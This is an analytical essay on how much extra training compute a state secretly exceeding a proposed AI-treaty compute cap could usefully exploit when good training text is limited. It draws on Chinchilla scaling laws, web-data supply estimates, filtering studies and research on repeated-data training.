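# What covert training compute above a treaty cap can buy when good data is scarce

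## Compute caps, covert surpluses and scaling laws

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. These are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute, written C, is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Some researchers have proposed putting such a cap into an international treaty to keep states and companies from building AI systems that nobody can control.

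A state that signed such a treaty might secretly train above the cap, and the other signatories would want to know how much it could gain. The usual way to estimate this is with a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and use to predict how a model's performance improves with compute. The standard scaling laws assume that the developer has new text to train on whenever it adds compute. But good text is finite, and a state with a hundred times the permitted compute may have no more of it than anyone else.

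### The cap in the MIRI proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the further training that developers give a finished base model, for instance to make it follow instructions or solve problems. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.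 Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute. The team would have preferred to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. An inspector can estimate FLOP before a run begins and check the estimate against chip use. The team concedes that FLOP is a rough measure, since a small run with good data and algorithms can produce a more capable model than a larger run with bad ones.

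The team set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, below the frontier of its day, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an AI that could automate AI research. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, OpenAI had used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, and a run at the cap would have cost around a million dollars. The margin also allows for better algorithms. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and it expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect.

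The limit on post-training covers models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so a treaty could not recall them, but it could still forbid large modifications. The 10^22 FLOP threshold spares inspectors from monitoring hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24. Monitoring runs between these two thresholds would also let the coalition see whether algorithms were still improving despite a ban on the relevant research.

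Earlier arms control treaties also set fixed limits of this kind. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so far below existing fleets that the signatories had to scrap warships.

MIRI expects the draft's research controls to slow improvements in data quality as well as in algorithms, at least to some extent. If that is right, a cheating state could not count on the rest of the world to keep producing better training data for it to use.

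### Thresholds in existing law, and the state of play

Compute thresholds already exist in law, but unlike a treaty cap, they impose duties on developers without limiting the size of training runs. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers that exceed 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents.

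No state has accepted a compute cap, as far as public reporting up to 4 December 2026 shows. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and relies mostly on internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Washington and Beijing have discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump has also declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Twenty-nine countries signed an AI treaty in July, but its purpose was to found an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Stan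 (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

The nearest thing to a cap is a clause in the SAFE AI Act, an American discussion draft. It would let a federal body limit the growth of capabilities or "inputs to the development of frontier models" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Those inputs presumably include compute. Another bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require developers of "advanced" AI to apply for government permits, and a new department would set the threshold for "advanced" (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Congress had passed neither by early December. The MIRI team wrote in 2025 that the political will for its agreement did not exist.

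### The surplus factor

If a signatory breaks the cap, the surplus factor, k, is the compute of its largest covert run divided by the cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, has k = 3. Under the same cap, a run reaches the European threshold at k = 10 and the Californian threshold at k = 100.

We consider here what a state gains from training with k times the compute cap if its supply of text does not grow with k. We assume that the compute exists and that nobody interrupts the run, and leave aside whether a state could find the chips and keep the run secret.

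If the supply of text did grow, extra compute could be measured in years of algorithmic progress. At the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that the MIRI team cites, training with three times the capped compute (k = 3) is worth about one year of progress, and k = 100 is worth a little over four. These equivalents are calculated from that rate and assume that a run with 100 times the compute is 100 times as useful as a run at the cap. Whether that holds depends on the data.

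### Held-out loss and the Chinchilla law

A language model reads text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how well it predicts, and lower is better. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Held-out loss is the loss on text that the developer kept out of training, so it tests what the model has learned in general.

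Loss measures how well a model predicts, and MIRI warns that a loss figure means nothing until someone ties it to real-world abilities. But scaling laws predict loss better than they predict anything else, so any estimate of a covert surplus's effect has to start with loss.

The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the AI company DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters after D training tokens:

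L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human text is not fully predictable, and no amount of compute reduces it. The model-size term, A/N^α, is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, since even an ideally trained small model cannot represent everything there is to know about text. The data term, B/D^β, is the added loss from training on a finite number of tokens. Both terms shrink slowly because their exponents are small. Doubling N cuts the model-size term by about a fifth, and doubling D cuts the data term by slightly less.

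A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, estimates training compute. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The pass back through the model that adjusts the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed count for models of different sizes and found that it was accurate to within about 10 per cent.

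DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Gopher's model-size term is lower, at 0.05 against 0.08, but its data term is higher, at 0.25 against 0.16. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, answering 67.6 per cent correctly compared with Gopher's 60.0. Gopher is a fair example of what happens when a developer uses its compute to train a bigger model without adding more text.

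### Why the best run grows its model and its data together

For a given C, a developer can choose a large N and a small D or the reverse, since only the product ND is fixed. Suppose it makes the model 1 per cent larger and so has to train on 1 per cent fewer tokens. The model-size term then falls by about α per cent of its value, and the data term rises by about β per cent of its value. The exchange pays until those two changes cancel, which happens when

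α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Now let C grow. The equality holds only if N^α and D^β grow in the same proportion, so a developer who enlarged the model and left the data alone would drift away from the best mix. Combining the condition with ND = C/6 gives the growth of each:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Because α and β are nearly equal, N and D each grow roughly as the square root of C. Hoffmann and colleagues report exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D (the rounded constants above give 0.45 and 0.55). They also estimated the exponents in two ways that don't use the formula. Finding the least compute that reached each loss on their training curves gave 0.50 for both, and comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. The second method gave similar exponents on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 for N and 0.47 for D on computer code.

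The best use of a hundredfold increase in compute is therefore about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens, or 8 and 12 times by the fitted formula. By the same formula, the part of the loss above E shrinks as C^−0.15 at the best mix. The table applies both results to a surplus factor k. This calculation is not from Hoffmann and colleagues, who did not write about treaties.

| Surplus factor k | Tokens needed, square-root rule | Tokens needed, fitted formula | Loss above E that remains, with enough fresh text |
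|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 85% |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.5 times | 70% |
| 30 | 5.5 times | 6.3 times | 59% |
| 100 | 10 times | 12 times | 49% |

Even with all the text it could use, a state that trained a model with a hundred times the compute cap would only halve the reducible part of the model's loss.

The methods agree much better on how fast the best number of tokens grows with compute than on the number itself. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the training curves give 1.5 trillion tokens and the fitted formula gives 4.1 trillion, or 22 against 61 tokens per parameter. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the best run would use about 2 trillion tokens on the lower estimate and 3 to 4 trillion on the higher. The team had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and noticed a slight curve in its data that the power law does not capture. Any estimate of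 when a covert run would exhaust its text is therefore uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

### Where the law stops applying

So far, D has counted tokens that the model sees for the first time. Hoffmann and colleagues assume a supply of text larger than any run uses. They found the same scaling on different datasets only "as long as one does not train for more than one epoch" (one full pass over the data), and they left repeated passes to later work. Their own flagship model, Chinchilla, already repeated some text, since its 1.4 trillion training tokens included 1.24 passes through its main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia.

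The formula gives a crude first estimate of what happens when the text runs out. Suppose the permitted run already uses every good token once, with the best balance of model size and data for its compute. If a cheating state has no new tokens and does not repeat any, C ≈ 6ND implies that it can use its surplus only to train a larger model, say k times as large. The data term stays the same. At the best balance, that term makes up α/(α+β), or about 55 per cent, of the loss above E, so at least that share of the avoidable loss would remain however large k became.

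At k = 100, about 64 per cent would remain, against 49 per cent with enough fresh text. With unlimited fresh text, about 18 times the cap's compute would reach the same loss, so more than four fifths of the extra compute would be wasted. This multiple, the fresh-equivalent factor, would be only about 50 even with an infinite surplus.

These figures extrapolate the formula to models hundreds of times larger than any in the fit, with very few tokens per parameter, so I would not trust the second significant digit. They also understate what the cheater can gain, because training on the same text again still helps somewhat.

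They also depend on the assumption that the text runs out exactly at the cap, and a real cap could be well above or below that point. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run with k = 100 would need about 20 trillion tokens on the lower of the two estimates. Under a cap of 10^26, the same k gives a run of 10^28 FLOP, which would need roughly 200 trillion tokens according to Hoffmann and colleagues' projections.

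## The training size at which good text runs out

The estimate that a covert run would waste most of its surplus compute was based on the assumption that the permitted run had already used every good token once. That is a strong assumption, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP is small by current standards. Whether it is true depends on how many tokens a run of a given size needs and how many good ones a state can find.

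### How many tokens a run needs

Let τ (tau) stand for the number of tokens per parameter, D/N. Putting N = D/τ into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 6D²/τ, so

D = √(τC/6)

Choosing τ is the hard part. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best value at roughly 20 and roughly 60, and later authors usually use 20. Published models often have much higher ratios. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,000 tokens per parameter as current practice for models that have to be cheap to run. The figures in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), imply about 670 for V4-Pro.

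The table applies the formula to four values of τ. The needs are in trillions of tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 60 | 700 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 11 | 18 |
| 10^25 | 5.8 | 10 | 34 | 58 |
| 10^26 | 18 | 32 | 110 | 183 |
| 10^27 | 58 | 100 | 340 | 580 |
| 10^28 | 183 | 320 | 1,100 | 1,800 |

The columns for 20 and 60 tokens per parameter apply to a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers go beyond 60 mainly because a small model is cheaper to run. By the Chinchilla formula, a run of 10^24 FLOP at 2,000 tokens per parameter has about a tenth more avoidable loss than a run at 60, but the model is a sixth of the size.

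A developer that trains on a lot of text at the cap may still be able to make good use of much more compute. Suppose a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP uses 18 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. A covert run with 100 times the compute (k = 100) could use the same tokens, once each, to train a model with 100 times as many parameters. That would be 20 tokens per parameter, which is still close to the best ratio on the lower of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates. The state would need no new text, but each answer from the larger model would take about 100 times as much compute.

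### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard estimate of the supply of text. The figures here come from its 2024 revision. The lead author works at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI.

The team first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They measured how often 100 chosen words occur in a large collection of clean web pages, looked up how many results Google returned for each word, and calculated how large the index must be to produce that many. This gave about 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, they put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the open archive of web pages from which most public datasets come,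 has about 130 trillion tokens.

As a check, they estimated how much text internet users upload each year and added up the yearly totals. That gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines do not reach.

Much of this text is too poor to be worth training on. Going by published filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that a developer could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to performance. They then multiplied by up to five, because a model gains something from seeing good text more than once. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*

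On these figures, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use up the stock at around 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 50,000 times MIRI's proposed cap. They expected this to happen most likely in 2028 and very probably by 2032. If developers trained on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the stock would run out at 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 6,000 times the cap.

The 300 trillion includes repeated use, whereas the table of token needs assumes a run sees each token once. Dividing the 300 trillion by a repetition multiplier of three to five leaves 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens of good text. This division is not in the paper, but the result agrees with about a fifth of the paper's 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web.

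Kim and colleagues quote yearly growth of 1.03 times for web text and 4 times for the compute that developers spend on pretraining (the main training run, on general text). Fourfold compute calls for twice the tokens at a fixed τ, so demand almost doubles relative to supply every year. A treaty cap would stop demand from growing for permitted runs, while the web would add about a third to its text over ten years. Demand could keep outgrowing supply only for covert runs.

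### Why good text runs out before text does

Teams that filter the web for quality end up with far less than 130 trillion tokens. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a deduplicated dataset of 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. It also lists the sizes of other open collections. RedPajama has 30 trillion tokens. DCLM-baseline, which keeps only the top 10 per cent of documents that had already passed simpler filters, has 3.6 trillion. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, has 1.3 trillion. The teams used different methods, but the stricter filters clearly leave very little.

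The formula can also be used in reverse to find the compute at which a training run would use up each supply in one pass. These figures are calculated from the sizes above.

| Supply | Unique tokens | Compute that uses it once, at 20 tokens per parameter | At 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| DCLM-baseline | 3.6 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Essential-Web | 24 trillion | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
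| DeepSeek's V4 corpus | 32 trillion | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Good text on the indexed web | 60 to 100 trillion | 1 to 3 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^27 |
| The whole indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | 8 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^28 |

The training size at which good text runs out varies by five orders of magnitude depending on what counts as good. If only text of FineWeb-Edu's quality counts, a training run at MIRI's cap would already exhaust the supply.

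Specialist text is scarcer still. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, less than half a per cent of Common Crawl is mathematics, and the mathematical collections it lists range from 12 billion tokens (OpenWebMath) to 264 billion (MegaMath). Essential AI trained a model of 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of general web text, then on 80 billion more tokens from one of several collections. When the extra tokens were more general web text, the model solved 4.8 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When they came from FineMath, a mathematical collection, it solved 26.4 per cent with the same compute. FineMath has only 32 billion tokens, so the better model must have seen much of it more than once.

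Suppose, for illustration, that a developer wants a tenth of its training text to be mathematical. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need 180 billion tokens of mathematics, which MegaMath could supply. A run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP would use up MegaMath, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to go through it seven times. So mathematical text from the open web starts to run short close to MIRI's cap.

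Developers deal with this by repeating their best sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source used to train Soofi S, a model funded by the German government, and how many times each was repeated. The developers first trained the model on about 20 trillion tokens of varied text, then switched to a mixture of their best web text, code, mathematics, reasoning and instruction data, with a larger share of German. That mixture came to 6.3 trillion tokens including repeats, and the model trained on 6.6 trillion in this phase, so it went through the mixture slightly more than once. The loss dropped sharply at the switch, which the team attributes to the change of dataset.

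Good text runs out much earlier in small languages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model with 2.5 billion parameters whose developers had 39 billion unique tokens for a training run of 50 billion. They also had 8.8 billion tokens of machine-translated Tamil but used only about 1.5 billion, because translated instruction data had made their previous model worse. The run was short of text even though it took less than 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of MIRI's cap.

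*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes two ways of finding more good text. The developers collected newer copies of the main code-hosting sites and searched more widely for web pages that contain code, which together gave 28 per cent more unique code tokens after the removal of near-duplicates. They also trained a classifier to find useful facts in web text that they would otherwise have rated medium to low in quality. The supply of good text depends partly on how hard a developer looks, so the sizes of today's open collections are a lower bound on what a determined state could assemble.

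### The best filter depends on the compute

A strict filter suits a small training run. With more compute, a developer has to repeat the filtered text more often, and eventually text it discarded becomes more useful than another pass through the text it kept.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this with CLIP models, which learn to match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and trained on between 32 million and 640 million samples, counting repeats. One filter, taken from the LAION image dataset, kept the best 10 per cent of pairs. At 128 million samples, models trained on those pairs were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than models trained on unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, unfiltered data was better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times.

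They found the same pattern when they varied the strictness of a second filter. With 32 million samples, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent gave the best results and keeping the top 40 per cent the worst, but at 640 million the order reversed. They explain this by assuming that a sample loses a fixed share of its usefulness with each repetition. The best samples start out more useful but lose that advantage as they are repeated.

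A state running covertly with a hundred times the permitted compute could therefore accept text that a permitted run would reject, so the supply of unique tokens, U, would grow somewhat with k. But Goyal and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to language models. CLIP models commonly train for 30 or 40 passes over their data, while language models rarely train for more than three or four. The crossover also came at about 35 passes, and Goyal and colleagues think it might come later with a larger pool.

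The evidence on language is mixed. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment by Marion and colleagues in which keeping the best tenth of the original Common Crawl text gave the best results. Adding the rest gave no benefit over repeating that tenth. But Villalobos and colleagues also report that careful selection helps less than tripling the amount of text, and that in another experiment it helped only as much as having about 20 per cent more text. If filtering gains so little, the text it removes can't be worthless. A state that ran out of its best text could probably keep training on worse text with a moderate loss in performance, as long as it had enough compute to train on more of it.

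### What developers say they use

Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 have not published their dataset sizes, so the evidence comes from open-weight models. The table shows token counts for five of them. The last two columns are calculated with C ≈ 6ND, where N counts only active parameters, the ones each token uses, because they determine the compute. Soofi S and both DeepSeek models have fewer active parameters than total parameters because they use a mixture of experts, a design that splits a large part of the model into many blocks and sends each token through only a few of them.

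| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 1,900 | 7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta, 2024) | 15 trillion | 70 billion | 210 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Soofi S (2026) | 27 trillion | 3.2 billion | 8,300 | 5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
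| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 | 1 × 10^25 |

Two of these runs would be legal under MIRI's cap. Soofi S used about half the compute the cap allows and 27 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as the formula recommends for a run at the cap, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Its developers wanted a model that is cheap to run, and they trained it on at most 512 chips in under two months.

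*DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. The two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, so each went through the corpus about once. The report does not separate unique tokens from repeated ones, so some sources could appear in the corpus several times. DeepSeek also filtered out automatically generated and templated web pages, because training on machine-made text can damage a model.

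Other 2026 reports give smaller counts. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-focused model trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion generated by other models because good Korean text is scarce. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, about 70 per cent of it from Nemotron, a family of datasets from Nvidia, so a developer can take most of its text from data that others have already cleaned. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.2 trillion, including synthetic text. Small differences between these counts mean little, because the same text used for Motif 3 would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under other developers' methods of splitting text into tokens.

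*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives training token counts for two older open models. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in its main stage and 3.2 trillion in later pretraining. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion in its main stage and only 150 billion in the later stages, where developers tend to concentrate their best text.

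Open models' use of text has grown more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues projected. They found that the datasets of notable language models had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have become about 86 trillion in two years, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion. Closed developers may have used more. Growth could have slowed because good text was hard to find or because developers had better uses for their compute, and token counts alone don't show which.

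Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to estimate how much text a run needs, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It was trained on 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter. The second figure is almost exactly the usual ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that use all their parameters for every token, so it doesn't settle which count matters. If the total matters, a design like V4-Pro's should have about 670 tokens per active parameter, and it would use up a corpus of 32 trillion tokens at around 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute that the table of supplies suggests.

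### Is there a shortage?

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, say that good text is already in short supply: "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck." They accept that raw text is abundant, but point out that leading developers filter aggressively, repeat small curated collections and finish training on specialist text. They add that in mathematics, code and small languages, the available text is often orders of magnitude less than the available compute could use.

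Kim and colleagues are more cautious. They expect compute to outgrow text and ask how developers should train when it does. To study this, they restricted their models to 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what is available. Lovelace and colleagues similarly trained on between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens. Because both teams created the shortage themselves, their experiments show how training behaves when data is scarce, but not whether developers face a shortage now.

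Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably get around the limit on public human text by using text written by models, using other kinds of data, and steadily improving how much a model learns per token. But they estimate that images amount to about 300 trillion tokens and video to about 1,350 trillion, which they think is too little to change the forecast much.

The best recent evidence against a shortage comes from comparing DeepSeek's two V4 models. They trained on nearly the same amount of text from the same corpus, but V4-Pro used about four times the compute of V4-Flash and has more than five times as many total parameters. In effect, the comparison shows the gain from a surplus factor of four with almost no extra text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the base model's score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, rose from 30.1 per cent for Flash to 55.2 for Pro, and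 on FACTS Parametric, a similar test, from 33.9 to 62.6. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, it rose from 68.3 to 73.5. Some scores hardly changed, such as reading comprehension on DROP (88.6 to 88.7), and one Chinese mathematics score fell from 93.6 to 90.9.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and DeepSeek changed a few training settings between them, so it isn't a clean experiment. But V4-Flash clearly had not learned everything there was to learn from its training text. Many of the facts it lacked were in the corpus, and a larger model could hold more of them.

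The two sides are partly talking about different things. Lovelace and colleagues are right that the best text, especially specialist text, is scarce enough that developers repeat it. But an entire run is data-constrained only if the optimal number of training tokens exceeds the number of unique tokens worth using. Going by the token counts that open developers publish, this has not clearly happened with general text at 10^25 FLOP, unless mixture-of-experts models need far more tokens per active parameter than the Chinchilla law implies.

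### Text that a state could add

A state may be able to use text that companies can't. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the largest private stores to judge whether firms could use them. Facebook's three billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which comes to 10 trillion tokens a year and perhaps 100 trillion over the platform's history. The team made similar estimates for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then used each platform's share of web traffic to scale its estimate up to all closed platforms. The results averaged 760 trillion tokens but ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion, so the true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller.

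Private messages contain a similar amount of text. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the paper estimates at 165 trillion tokens a year and over a quadrillion in total. The yearly estimate looks too low because the paper counts an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens. At its own rate of 0.8 words per token, the average should be about 7 tokens, which gives roughly 260 trillion a year. E-mail might add another 625 trillion a year if one in ten e-mails is unique.

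Villalobos and colleagues list several reasons why a firm would struggle to use this text. Training on it would violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is likely to be worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies own different parts of it. A government secretly breaking a treaty would worry less about privacy law and could order companies in its territory to hand over their data. But it could not compel foreign companies, and no government has jurisdiction over all the large platforms.

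The bigger problem with text from closed platforms and messages is its quality. An average tweet has about seven tokens, and short personal messages contain little mathematics, engineering or science, so private messages would add mostly the text a state needs least. If all this text were as useful as web pages, it would raise the raw stock to about 3 quadrillion tokens, six times the indexed web. Because compute grows with the square of the tokens, that would be enough for training runs with about 36 times as much compute.

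Official records could be more valuable. Governments hold court files, medical records and internal reports from their own laboratories, much of which never reaches the web. These records would be valuable for their subjects, since a few hundred billion tokens of technical reports would match the largest open mathematical collection in size. They might help a covert programme in a particular field, such as weapons design, without adding much to its general supply of text.

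A state could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This is impractical for general text, but the numbers are smaller for specialist text. By the same arithmetic, about 11,000 people could type 100 billion tokens in a year. Good mathematics takes longer to write, but even at a twentieth of that speed, the same amount would take about 220,000 people, which a large state could afford if it wanted the text badly enough.

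### The caps at which the premise holds

The next table shows the surplus factor at which a covert run would exhaust the state's supply of good text. The first column of results assumes the state can gather a corpus the size of DeepSeek's, and the second assumes it can gather all the good text on the indexed web. Each range starts at the figure for 60 tokens per parameter and ends at the figure for 20. The ranges in the second column also allow for uncertainty over whether there are 60 or 100 trillion good tokens. The figures are calculated from the supplies above, and no source applies them to a treaty.

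| Cap (FLOP) | k at which a run outgrows 32 trillion tokens | k at which it outgrows all good text on the indexed web |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100 to 300 | 360 to 3,000 |
| 10^25 | 10 to 30 | 36 to 300 |
| 10^26 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 30 |
| 10^27 | already outgrown at the cap | at the cap, or up to k = 3 |

At MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, general text is not yet scarce. A permitted run needs about 2 to 3 trillion tokens, and a run with k = 100 needs 18 to 32 trillion, which several developers have already assembled. Under a cap of 10^25, a state with a corpus like DeepSeek's would have enough text for a run at the cap but would start to run short at k = 10 or a little above. Under a cap of 10^26, such a state would already be roughly at the limit of its text in a permitted run, and a more thorough search for text would delay the shortage only to somewhere between k = 4 and k = 30. Under a cap of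 10^27 or higher, text would be scarce for everyone, even at the cap.

A state training mixture-of-experts models could run out of good text at a smaller k. If these models need 670 tokens per active parameter, as in V4-Pro, a state under MIRI's cap would need more text than a corpus of 32 trillion tokens at about k = 10, and more than all the good text on the indexed web somewhere between k = 30 and k = 90. It could avoid the shortage by activating more parameters for each token, but it would lose some of the efficiency that makes the design attractive.

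The other exception at MIRI's cap is specialist text. A covert run that drew a tenth of its tokens from mathematics on the open web would exhaust the largest collection at about k = 2, and one that used only text filtered as carefully as DCLM-baseline would run out between k = 1 and k = 4. Beyond these limits, a state has to repeat its best text, make more of it, or add worse text.

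## What training repeatedly on the same text is worth

A state that has used all its good text once can train on it again. The second pass uses as much compute as the first, but the model has already learned some of what the text contains. The value of surplus compute without new text therefore depends largely on how quickly the gains shrink with each extra pass.

### Earlier advice against repetition

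Developers used to train routinely on repeated text. OpenAI's first GPT model went through its training text 100 times and Google's BERT 40 times, as Komatsuzaki noted in *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019). He thought this wasted compute. To test this, he trained a model of 45 million parameters for 10 epochs on 45 million tokens, and an identical model for one epoch on 450 million tokens. The model trained on fresh text took 20,000 steps to match the best loss that the other reached in 65,000. The speed-up was smaller for a smaller model (1.9 times) and about the same for a larger one (3.3 times).

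Komatsuzaki assumed that a developer could always collect more web pages. His results show that fresh text is better than repeated text, but a state without fresh text has to either repeat the text it has or stop training.

A second warning came from *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The team trained each model on 100 billion tokens, usually with 90 per cent unique text and 10 per cent copies of a small subset. When they repeated 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one half its size. Repeating text a few times or a very large number of times did little damage. The damage was worst in between, at the point where the model had just memorised the repeated text, and the team suspects that memorising it took up much of the model's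 capacity. The ability to copy a passage suffered most. With only 3 per cent repeated text, some models copied as badly as models a third their size, although their overall loss was hardly worse.

The harmful number of repeats fell as models grew. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated this trend and predicted significant harm from only two repeats in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though they expected less damage in longer training runs. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) examined the same problem under the name "multi-epoch degradation" and tried out existing remedies. It found that the degradation was worse in larger models, according to Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*

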